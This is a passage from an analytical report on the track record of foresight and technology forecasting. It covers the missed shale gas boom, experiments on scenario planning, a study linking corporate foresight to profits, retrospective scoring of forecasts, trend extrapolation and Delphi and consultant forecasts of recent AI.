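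Another explanation is that only a few small drillers had the knowledge. Wang and Xue (2014), in *The Market Structure of Shale Gas Drilling in the United States*, found that the industry was highly concentrated in its experimental stage, and AAPG Wiki, a reference site for petroleum geologists, also credits independents led by Mitchell. This explanation fits the years before 2002 well. Mitchell Energy put itself up for sale in 1999 and failed to find a buyer, so most of the industry evidently doubted the Barnett Shale's potential.

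But it was a poorly kept secret. Texas publishes the output of its gas wells, and Devon's chief executive, Larry Nichols, later recalled asking his engineers why Mitchell's production was rising if fracturing shale did not work. Devon's purchase of Mitchell was public by the time the council started its study. The council's chairman ran an independent producer, and such companies accounted for about 70% of American production. The information was available, but few people looked for it.

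How forecasters treated technology explains more of the record. The council assumed that technology would improve steadily and attributed 14% of production in 2025 to expected advances. It wrote that neither of its scenarios "attempts to speculate on ground-breaking new technology". It thought such a change too unlikely to include. The EIA admitted in 2003 that it had recently been too optimistic about gas technology, which probably discouraged it from making bolder forecasts.

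Shale crews learned from each well how to make the next one cheaper or more productive. This made more sites worth drilling, which gave crews more practice. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the unexpected growth to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery of the gas in the rock. The later rows of the table are the best evidence for this explanation. By 2013 every forecaster knew about shale, and large companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on it. The EIA's projection for 2030 still proved too low within two years, so ignorance of shale can't fully explain the error.

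The last explanation is that each pair of scenarios shared its most damaging assumption. The council's two scenarios differed in government policy, but in both, imports met 22% or 23% of American demand in 2025. Shell's two also differed mainly in policy, and both assumed tight supply. A second scenario protects a company only against the things that vary between the two. A manager who had tested a plan against both might reasonably have felt safer than one who had seen a single forecast, but neither scenario tested the plan against abundant supply.

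Adding an optimistic case would have helped only if it had been optimistic enough. The council did test its scenarios against different estimates of how much gas was in the ground. The EIA publishes a case in which companies find more gas and improve their technology faster, but in some years actual production exceeded even the production projected in that case.

Wack's team had treated oil scarcity as settled in 1972 and been right, so doing the same with gas was not foolish in itself. Planners usually can't tell in advance which of their certainties will fail, but they can write down what would have to happen for each one to be wrong. In 2008, the assumption that American gas would stay scarce would be wrong if drillers repeated in Pennsylvania and Louisiana what they had already done in Texas.

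## Does foresight work improve judgement and company results?

Shell's planners missed the shale boom, but they might have done even worse without scenarios. Case histories can't show whether foresight work helps, because nobody knows what a company would have decided without it. Some researchers therefore run experiments to test whether scenarios improve people's judgement, and others compare the results of companies that are better and worse at foresight.

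Experiments on foresight methods are scarce. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. One obstacle is Henry Mintzberg's old objection that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. The objection is fair, but the usual alternative is the success story, and *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* points out that such stories don't show when scenarios fail or why they work.

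### Wider ranges

When managers give a range they are 90% sure will contain next year's sales, they usually make it too narrow. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios help with this. Business students picked strategic questions, such as a company's future profit margin or market share, and gave a best estimate and a range for each. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

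Schoemaker explains this as one bias counteracting another. People find a detailed story more likely than they should, so a vivid story about an extreme outcome makes that outcome seem possible, and they widen their ranges to include it.

Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve, and one manager at Calder Heating gives "90%" ranges that contain the truth only half the time. If scenarios make those ranges 50% wider, they will contain it about 69% of the time, which is closer to 90% but still short of it. A second manager's ranges already contain the truth 90% of the time. Making them 50% wider raises this to almost 99%, and Calder may pay for spare factory capacity it will hardly ever need.

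Widening a forecast range does little to help even overconfident forecasters if the change is large enough. Suppose a planner in 2008 had guessed that American shale gas output in 2030 would be between 1 and 4 trillion cubic feet. Doubling the width of that range would still have left it far below what companies were already producing by 2022.

Schoemaker's experiment also had no control group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek ran an experiment with one and got the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of measures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their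 subject better.

### Freight experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on people with relevant experience. They ran day-long workshops for a state transport department, a port and a federal agency in the United States that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. Each spent the morning on one scenario and judged how useful the proposed investments would be in it. In the afternoon, everyone heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

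The experts' overall confidence hardly moved. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. They changed about 70% of their individual answers, but the gains and losses in confidence cancelled out. (There was no control group here either, and people who fill in the same form twice within a week will change some answers anyway.)

Scenarios did make the experts more flexible. At the federal agency, 27 of them chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. For each kind, the options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for that kind. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%.

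This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for a company that may face a discontinuity, because a flexible plan does less damage when the forecast is wrong. But the experts could see from the questionnaire how flexible each option was, and after a day of discussing uncertainty they could probably guess which answer the organisers hoped for. Their answers were anonymous, which slightly reduces the pressure to give that answer.

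The morning sessions also had the less welcome effect of shifting experts' judgements towards what suited their assigned scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% were against it. The organisers had assigned the scenarios largely at random, so an expert's assignment gave no reason to think that scenario more likely than the others. Some of the changes may have reflected real learning, since a scenario can reveal a use for a rail line that nobody had considered, but others probably happened because the experts found the story persuasive.

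Experts who had been certain beforehand may have needed the scenarios most, but they changed only 37% of their answers after the morning session, compared with 71% for the whole group.

### When the possibilities add up to 130%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a more serious problem in experiments for his 2005 book on political forecasting. He sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes forecast better. One might expect scenario exercises to improve forecasts by making hedgehogs think more like foxes.

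According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. Experts then gave a set of alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100%, and more detail made the error worse. The effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

A manager at Calder could make the same mistake. Before a scenario exercise, the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that heat pumps will outsell boilers within ten years. The team then writes five stories, each with a different main cause, and the manager gives a probability to each.

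| Outcome | Before | After, story by story | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps outsell boilers | 20% | Cheap imports 15%, a ban on new boilers 20%, free pumps from electricity suppliers 10% | 45% |
| Boilers stay ahead | 80% | Gas stays cheap 50%, installers resist heat pumps 35% | 85% |
| All outcomes | 100% | | 130% |

Each number looks reasonable alone, but only one of the outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 130%. If the manager scales them down to fit, the chance that heat pumps win becomes 45 ÷ 130, or about 35%. That is 15 percentage points above the original 20%, although nobody has learned anything new about heat pumps. If 20% was right, the manager's expected Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to about 0.18.

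Tetlock's foxes did roughly this. When he pointed out the inconsistency, they moved towards the probabilities they had formed during the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to go back to their original ones. According to LeCompte, the evidence that accuracy fell is limited, but the drop was largest among the foxes, so the exercises may have done the most harm to the best forecasters.

These experts already tended to overestimate the chance of change, and the scenarios made them overestimate it more. The analysts who forecast Android's growth and the agencies that forecast shale gas underestimated change, so the same effect would have improved their forecasts. But a planning team can't know beforehand whether it is overestimating or underestimating change.

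### Framing, priming and past success

Scenario planning may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same option is described. For example, a project with a 60% chance of success sounds better than one with a 40% chance of failure. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

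What people see or hear before a workshop can also bias the scenarios they write. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Seeing a one-sided but real picture of the business world first could dramatically change the futures they imagined. If Calder's facilitator opened the day with a news report about cheap gas, the managers might assume cheap gas in all four scenarios.

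The experiment closest to the position of Kodak or Nokia is Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), in which people played a business game where a winning strategy stopped working. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the one that now worked. But the exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. This suggests it would help incumbents less, since they usually gained their position through a strategy that did very well.

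The game was also designed to reward switching, so it could not show whether scenarios help people tell a real discontinuity from a false alarm. Companies can lose money by switching early, as Knight-Ridder did when it lost $50 million on Viewtron.

Whether scenario planning works also depends on the organisation. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a scenario project that succeeded with one that failed, and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off hard choices or pass responsibility to others. If scenarios work mainly in companies already willing to change, those companies may do better than others with or without scenarios. This makes comparisons between companies hard to interpret.

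### The 33% and the 200%

The best-known comparison, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018), reported that companies that were well prepared for the future had 33% higher profitability and that their market value grew 200% more. Advocates of foresight often quote these two figures.

In autumn 2008, the researchers invited 467 European multinationals to fill in a questionnaire. Of these, 135 took part, and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. Ten questions measured how much foresight a company needed, based on how complex its surroundings were and how fast and unpredictably they changed. Another 35 measured how mature the company's foresight work was in noticing changes, working out what they meant, and trying out responses.

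Rohrbeck and Kum converted the answers into levels from one to four. A company's need for foresight was the higher of its scores for complexity and rate of change, since either could create a need. Its maturity was the lowest of its three scores, on the reasoning that the weakest area limits the whole. They then sorted the companies into four groups by comparing need with maturity, and looked up how the companies were doing in 2015. The table combines their results with figures from a 2018 presentation by Rohrbeck.

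| Group in 2008 | Maturity compared with need | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic | Higher | 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | 9% | −1% |
| All companies | | 12% | 25% |

The famous figures are relative differences. Vigilant companies had a profitability of 16% against an average of 12%, which is four percentage points, or a third, higher. Profitability was measured by earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, presumably as a share of sales. The vigilant companies' market value grew by 75% against an average of 25%, which is three times as much, or "200%" more.

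Rohrbeck and Kum found profit data for only 70 of the 83 companies, and only 42 of those were publicly traded. Rohrbeck's presentation shows both results without a sample size, directly after a slide about 200 companies, so readers could easily attach the wrong sample size to them.

The vigilant group was much smaller. In one test, a single company made up 5% of it, so the group had about 20 members. It was probably even smaller in the market value comparison. If three in ten of the 42 listed companies were vulnerable, the averages in the table are consistent only if about nine were vigilant. In a group of nine, one company whose value had grown sixfold would raise the average by more than 50 percentage points, enough to account for the group's entire lead over the sample.

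### Other explanations for the result

Besides comparing averages, Rohrbeck and Kum identified the top and bottom fifth of companies within each industry. This keeps companies from looking well prepared just because their industry is profitable. Of the top performers in 2015, 63% had been vigilant in 2008, compared with 24% of the bottom performers.

The study used no statistical tests and counted any difference above 15% as significant. Its percentages are consistent with 10 of 16 top performers and 4 of 17 bottom performers being vigilant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, which is only weak evidence because the study made many comparisons. The headline profitability figures also seem to pool all the industries, and a telecom operator normally has a far higher margin on this measure than a supermarket. A few extra telecom companies in the vigilant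 group could explain part of the four-point difference in profitability.

Missing companies may also have skewed the result. About 30 of the original 83 companies were vigilant, but the profitability test included only 20 of them. Rohrbeck and Kum say only that they could not get data for every company. Some of the missing ten or so may have been private, but others may have failed or been sold to a rival. If the remaining 20 averaged 16% profitability and the missing ten would have averaged 4%, the full group would have averaged 12%, the same as the other companies.

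Successful companies can afford better foresight departments, so high profits might lead to better foresight rather than result from it. To check for this, the researchers compared preparedness with performance in 2008 itself and found that the top performers were less well prepared than the bottom ones. This counts against the idea that vigilant companies were simply rich or well run to begin with.

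By 2015, 40% of vigilant companies had moved up a performance group, compared with 9% of the rest, but there may be an explanation other than foresight. Companies at the bottom of their industry have more room to rise than to fall, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If struggling companies were more often vigilant, vigilant companies would tend to climb even if foresight did nothing. But a return to normal can't easily explain why so many vigilant companies finished at the top, so foresight may still have contributed.

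Companies that did more foresight than they needed performed about as badly as those that did too little, so the result does not mean that more foresight brings more profit. A company with little need for foresight and little foresight also counted as vigilant. Only about 24 of the 83 companies reached the two higher levels of maturity, so at least six of the 30 vigilant companies had low or moderate maturity.

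The researchers also used interviews and public sources to look for signs that foresight had caused the success. They describe a vigilant food producer that moved early into sugar-free and organic products, and a non-vigilant chemical supplier that failed to see its main product becoming a commodity. These stories are plausible, but Rohrbeck and Kum chose them from the companies that fitted their prediction. Examining vigilant companies that declined, or unprepared ones that prospered, would have been a better test. They call for studies with larger samples that also account for research spending, past performance and ownership.

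### Growth and agility

An earlier comparison had a similar result and a similar weakness. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported that companies using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, stronger companies may just be more likely to take up scenario planning.

Following the same people through a scenario project avoids some of this difficulty. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) reports on two-axis scenario projects of about four months each in four organisations. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and asked managers to comment on them. At the start and end of the projects, 42 participants rated how well their organisation set strategy, noticed changes, tested responses and carried them out.

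None of the four ratings changed significantly, and the largest average difference was 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The sample was slightly smaller than the planned 45 people, but a big effect on opinions would probably still have shown up. The study might have missed an effect on the organisations themselves, because participants answered the second questionnaire at the end of the last workshop, before they could use what they had learned. Still, four months of work surprisingly did not even make people feel more agile, given how highly the executives in Schwarz and Kleine's survey rated foresight.

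None of these experiments or comparisons measured whether anyone foresaw a technological discontinuity. A company's confidence, flexibility and profit may all improve even if it fails to see one coming. Three of the ten vigilant companies at the top of their industries in 2015 were carmakers, and Rohrbeck and Kum describe one of them as a leader in electric and hybrid motors. Five years after their study ended, foreign carmakers began losing the Chinese market to local companies that made electric cars.

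## Which features went with successful anticipation?

Some researchers collect hundreds of old technology forecasts, check which ones came true, and look for what the successful ones had in common. Their findings are more consistent about which subjects are easy to forecast than about the factors a planner can control.

### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

Fye et al. compared forecasts on nine features, including the method, the field and how many years ahead they looked. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

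*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed a larger error. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years and still count as a success, while a three-year forecast had to be off by less than a year.

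Forecasting method was the only other feature with a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But expert judgement produced the most forecasts of events that happened at some point, so Fye et al. rated experts better at predicting whether an event would happen than at predicting when.

Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, also ran two larger ones. In 2012, working for the US Department of Defense, her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts that used numerical trends or had short horizons again did better, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right.

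The other study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), checked 435 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, on subjects from city populations to spacecraft. The table leaves out a few extreme misses and two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column is derived from her figures.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at any date |
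|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Here the expert forecasts ranked last on both whether predicted events would happen and when, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. However, all but one of them came from a single 1964 RAND study, one of the first large Delphi exercises, whose panel considered topics such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Most growing cities eventually reach their projected population, but a universal vaccine may never arrive, so the differences in the table partly reflect subject rather than method. Even among the trend forecasts, the success rate ranged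 from 20% in a report on agriculture to 68% in one by NASA.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, but her figures don't support this. She put a random guess's chance of success at 21%, while the experts' success rate was 17%. Her test showed only that the experts did not do significantly worse than guessing. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he called its results difficult to learn from and its random-guess baseline unconvincing.

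### Computers and everything else

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

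Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's list passed evaluation. The figure was about 80% in computers and communications and below half in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on the list, so they seem to have been very overconfident.

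Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts two years before most were due. A forecast counted as entirely true if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

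The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if half-right forecasts count as right, and about 3.5% of the time if they count as wrong.

The scores are probably somewhat generous. One source predicted that aircraft and ground vehicles would not carry laser weapons, and two others predicted airborne lasers that could shoot down aircraft, so the list was likely to earn a point on lasers whatever happened. Armies also fund many of the technologies their officers forecast.

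### Why 14% and 76% are not comparable

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 predicts that armies will have a robot scout by 2015, and the first one enters experimental use in 2005. Fye et al. would count this forecast as wrong, because it is off by ten years and their rule allows an error of six. Kott and Perconti would give it the full score, because the robot existed by the due date. Albright's panel would have voted on whether it was a good prediction.

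The studies also differed in which forecasts they scored. Kott and Perconti included only forecasts with horizons of about twenty years or more, which Fye et al. had removed as outliers. Mullins's 2018 set included 128 technology forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, and 37% of them succeeded under the same 30% rule that had produced the 14% figure. Open Philanthropy had picked the source documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference.

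These rates, like the Japanese figures, don't count the important technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a more profound limitation than any of their difficulties with judging.

### Extending a trend

One of the simplest forecasting methods has the best record. It takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of a technology's cost over the recent past and extends it into the future. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses this method, assuming that each year's change is a fixed average amount plus a random shock.

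They can also estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and t is the number of years ahead, then in the simplest version of the model:

Variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term appears because the shocks add up from year to year. A forecaster with only a few years of data will also misjudge the trend, and the t²/m term captures how this error grows with every year the trend is extended.

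Suppose the installed cost of a heat pump has fallen by about 7% a year for ten years, with yearly shocks of about 8%, and is still three times that of a Calder Heating boiler. The central forecast is that the cost will halve in the next ten years, but the 90% range runs from about a quarter of today's cost to almost all of it. If boiler prices stay the same, heat pumps have about a 15% chance of matching them by the tenth year and about a two-in-three chance by the twentieth. These probabilities are more useful to Calder's board than a Delphi panel's median estimate of the year when that will happen.

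Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to twenty years ahead and using only the previous five yearly changes. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors were about as large as the model predicted. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 the price had fallen by more than two-thirds.

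The test relied partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because these showed no clear improvement over the whole record. Shell's planners did not have the whole record when the company bought into a reactor business in 1973. The results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and a company can't be sure beforehand which ones will.

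*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) offers a fairer comparison with experts. It checks expert and trend-model forecasts for the same six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend models came closer than the experts, and their ranges were better at capturing the true cost. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

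*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that basing the trend on cumulative production instead of time made forecasts only slightly more accurate.

Extrapolation can also go badly wrong if the forecaster chooses the numbers carelessly. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year each year. Luu, who graded the predictions of several futurists, puts the American increase at about 0.2 years. Luu judged 7% of one list of Kurzweil's predictions correct, while an admirer had scored the same list at 86%. Luu is a strict marker, but Kurzweil did tend to assume exponential growth without looking closely at what was driving it.

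### Features that go with accuracy

The feature most consistently linked to successful anticipation was the field of technology being forecast. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye et al. all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others, and in the Japanese surveys a high share of such forecasts came true in full. Albright attributes this to computers already improving steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. That is plausible, but Kodak, Nokia and the newspapers all lost their businesses to information technology even though they had forecast much of it correctly.

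A short horizon probably helps, though less reliably than the drop from 38% to 14% suggests. In Mullins's 2018 study, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond twenty. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) also found that longer horizons did not reduce the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Even short-range forecasts can miss discontinuities. Gartner badly underestimated Android three years ahead, and American forecasters missed the shale boom a year or two before it began.

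The evidence for extending measured trends is also good, mainly because Meng and colleagues compared methods on the same technologies. Extending a trend helps when a steady fall in cost produces the discontinuity, as it did with solar panels, but it gave the wrong answer for American gas in 2003.

The evidence that outside or minority voices are better at anticipating discontinuities is weak. None of the large studies recorded whether a forecast came from a dissenter, and the far-sighted minorities in the Japanese surveys were identified only after their forecasts proved right. Luu found that the better predictors knew their field deeply and learned from their mistakes, which supports listening to informed people rather than to outsiders as such. But Luu picked those predictors from memory, after finding that every futurist on an independent list had a poor record.

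### Features that make a forecast useful

A forecast can be useful without being very accurate. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes this point about technology forecasting in general, and Kodak's 1981 estimate that it had about ten years to prepare is a good example.

Dated and specific claims belong among these features because a specific forecast can be wrong in more ways. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anybody could check. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. No manager could have known when to act on that forecast or when to give up on it. The scoring studies can't show whether specific forecasts lead to better decisions, because they excluded the vaguest forecasts and did not look at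 decisions.

Varying the core assumption means writing at least one scenario in which the belief behind the company's plans is false. The case for this rests mostly on logic and examples such as shale, but there is also some evidence that planners rarely do it. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 publications, cites an argument that two-axis scenarios tend to exclude surprising developments because these developments seem inconsistent with the rest of the scenario. It also describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies, in which 11 included a discontinuity but none of the studies built on formal models did.

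The quantitative methods that are most accurate on average seem the least likely to include a break in the trend, so a company that chose methods by average accuracy could have no scenario for the event that ruins it. It therefore seems sensible to use trends for the expected path and keep a separate scenario in which the trend fails.

The evidence for signposts is mainly anecdotal, such as the story of Visa's quarterly checks on internet payment services. Kott and Perconti also cite case studies in which Lerner and colleagues (2015) found that frequent revisions improved forecasts of new medical technologies. Revised forecasts should be more accurate anyway, because they are made closer to the events they predict. A company still benefits from the better forecast if it arrives in time to change a decision.

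There is even less direct evidence that it helps to name a decision-maker who must respond to a warning. Scanning units without a tight link to planning tended not to survive, and Rohrbeck and Kum treated the ability to respond as part of mature foresight, but neither isolates the effect of giving one person the job. Naming someone may not help when the company can't fix the problem. Managers may reject scenarios that identify threats with no viable response, according to the European Environment Agency's review, and Kodak's managers found no good response even though they accepted the threat.

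### The features in five famous cases

The table uses these features to compare Shell's 1972 scenarios, Knight-Ridder's work on videotex and tablets, Kodak's 1981 study, Nokia's expectations around 2000, and the National Petroleum Council's 2003 report on gas. "Unknown" means the published accounts do not settle the question.

| Feature | 1973 | Internet | Kodak | Nokia | Shale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
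| Change came within ten years | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mainly information technology | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Used measured trends | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Dated, specific claim | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minority or outside view reached the top | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| Scenarios varied the core assumption | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
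| Signposts reviewed regularly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Named person had to respond | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| *Result: named the change* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| *Result: acted in good time* | Partly | Too early | Early, but without lasting profit | Too late on software | No |

No feature in the table consistently distinguishes the successes from the failures. The council's report had a short horizon, used measured trends and gave figures for specific dates, yet it missed the shale boom almost completely. Kodak had most of the checkable features and still went bankrupt. Shell in 1972 is the only case known to have varied the core assumption. It is arguably also the most successful, but it is a single case, and the shock was political rather than technological.

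Sixteen of the forty feature entries are unknown, and twelve are in the rows on scenarios, signposts and decision-makers. These are also the features consultants recommend most readily. Companies may well have had signposts that nobody thought worth mentioning afterwards.

Hindsight affects the known entries too. When the council's experts assessed American gas in 2003, they made dozens of assumptions, about economic growth, the weather, pipelines and permits, and any of them might have proved wrong. Scarce supply is now easy to pick out as the core assumption, but someone who did not know the outcome might have filled in that row differently.

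The cases are also famous because of how they ended. A proper test would take every large company in an industry before a possible discontinuity, use dated documents to record which features each one had, and then wait to see what happened. It would also have to include expected discontinuities that never came. If the planners of Exxon's abandoned oil project in Colorado had a dated forecast, measured trends and an executive with orders to respond, Exxon would have more of the features than most companies in the table, even though it abandoned the project.

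## How well did foresight exercises anticipate recent AI?

The Japanese government's Delphi surveys show which questions about AI a large panel of experts thought worth asking over four decades. *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) counts the survey topics that mention AI by name. There were 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none among the 832 topics of 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025, when about one topic in twenty mentioned AI.

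The panel had therefore stopped asking about AI just before the present boom began in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin using deep learning. In this method, which today's chatbots also use, a computer network with many layers learns from examples.

The choice of AI topics seems to have followed fashion. Organisers choose topics a few years before a survey appears, so the 1987 topics date from the early 1980s, when an earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI was building. They included a workstation that does a secretary's job and an artificial intelligence made by joining chips to living cells. By 2005 the only one left was a chip that could understand emotions.

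The experts' ratings of importance also follow events. Koiwai (2026) reports that a portable sensor for detecting infections scored 1.00 for importance in 2019 and 1.44 in a repeat survey in 2021, after Covid-19 arrived. In the newest survey, the five highest-scoring topics are battery recycling, urban floods, river embankments, intrusions into control systems and weather forecasting. The experts answered in the summer of 2024, more than eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Japan has many floods and few minerals, so the ranking is reasonable for a government, but it would not have led a company to look at AI first.

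### Text generators in the 2019 survey

The keyword count missed the most relevant topic, which described AI in other words. The topic appeared in the 2019 survey and covered technology that automatically produces whatever text, images or sound a user wants, at a level that seems natural to people. This is a good description of generative AI, and the panel wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT.

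The dates were less accurate. In NISTEP's *11th Science and Technology Foresight Survey: Preliminary Delphi Results* (2019), the median forecast from 199 experts was that the technology would be possible in 2027 and available in Japan in 2029. The table compares this and some related forecasts with what happened.

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Possible | Available in Japan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
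| Natural-seeming text, images and sound | 2027 | 2029 | Text and images in 2022, whole songs by 2024 |
| Conversation that feels natural to people | 2028 | 2030 | Typed in 2022, spoken by 2024 |
| AI secretary that arranges meetings and drafts reports | 2027 | 2030 | Personal agents on sale in 2026 do parts of this |
| Software that writes, debugs and tests programs | 2029 | 2032 | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies in 2026 |
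| AI automates most tasks and about 30% of working-age people do not work | 2032 | 2036 | Not yet |

The ten-year forecast for generated text and images was about seven years too late. The experts had a recent clue in GPT-2, a program that could write several passable paragraphs in a row. OpenAI announced it six days before the first round opened on 20 February 2019.

The format of the questionnaire explains some of the error. Experts chose from five-year bands, so anyone who expected the technology in 2022 could only tick "2025 or earlier". For 84 of the 107 computing topics, the forecast date for technical feasibility fell between 2026 and 2030. A forecast of 2027 therefore meant little more than that the panel expected the technology in the medium term, as it did for most topics.

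The panel also did not pick out generative AI as important. The topic scored 0.74 on a scale from −2 to +2. Computing topics averaged 0.86, according to NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* summary report, and robots that inspect buildings scored 1.50. On the five tests, the panel named the change but was wrong about its timing and gave no sign of expecting its scale.

### Forecasts for sale

Companies could get similar forecasts from consultants. In 2017 McKinsey estimated when AI would reach human level in various capabilities that people use at work. It revised the dates in 2023, and its *What's the future of generative AI* shows both sets side by side. The years below are approximate midpoints of McKinsey's ranges.

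| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Coordinating with several others | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Sensing emotions | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |

An employer who planned around the 2017 estimates would have expected clerks, translators and call-centre staff to be safe from chatbots for a generation. Language matters to such a plan because McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates that activities requiring an understanding of language take up 25% of all working time.

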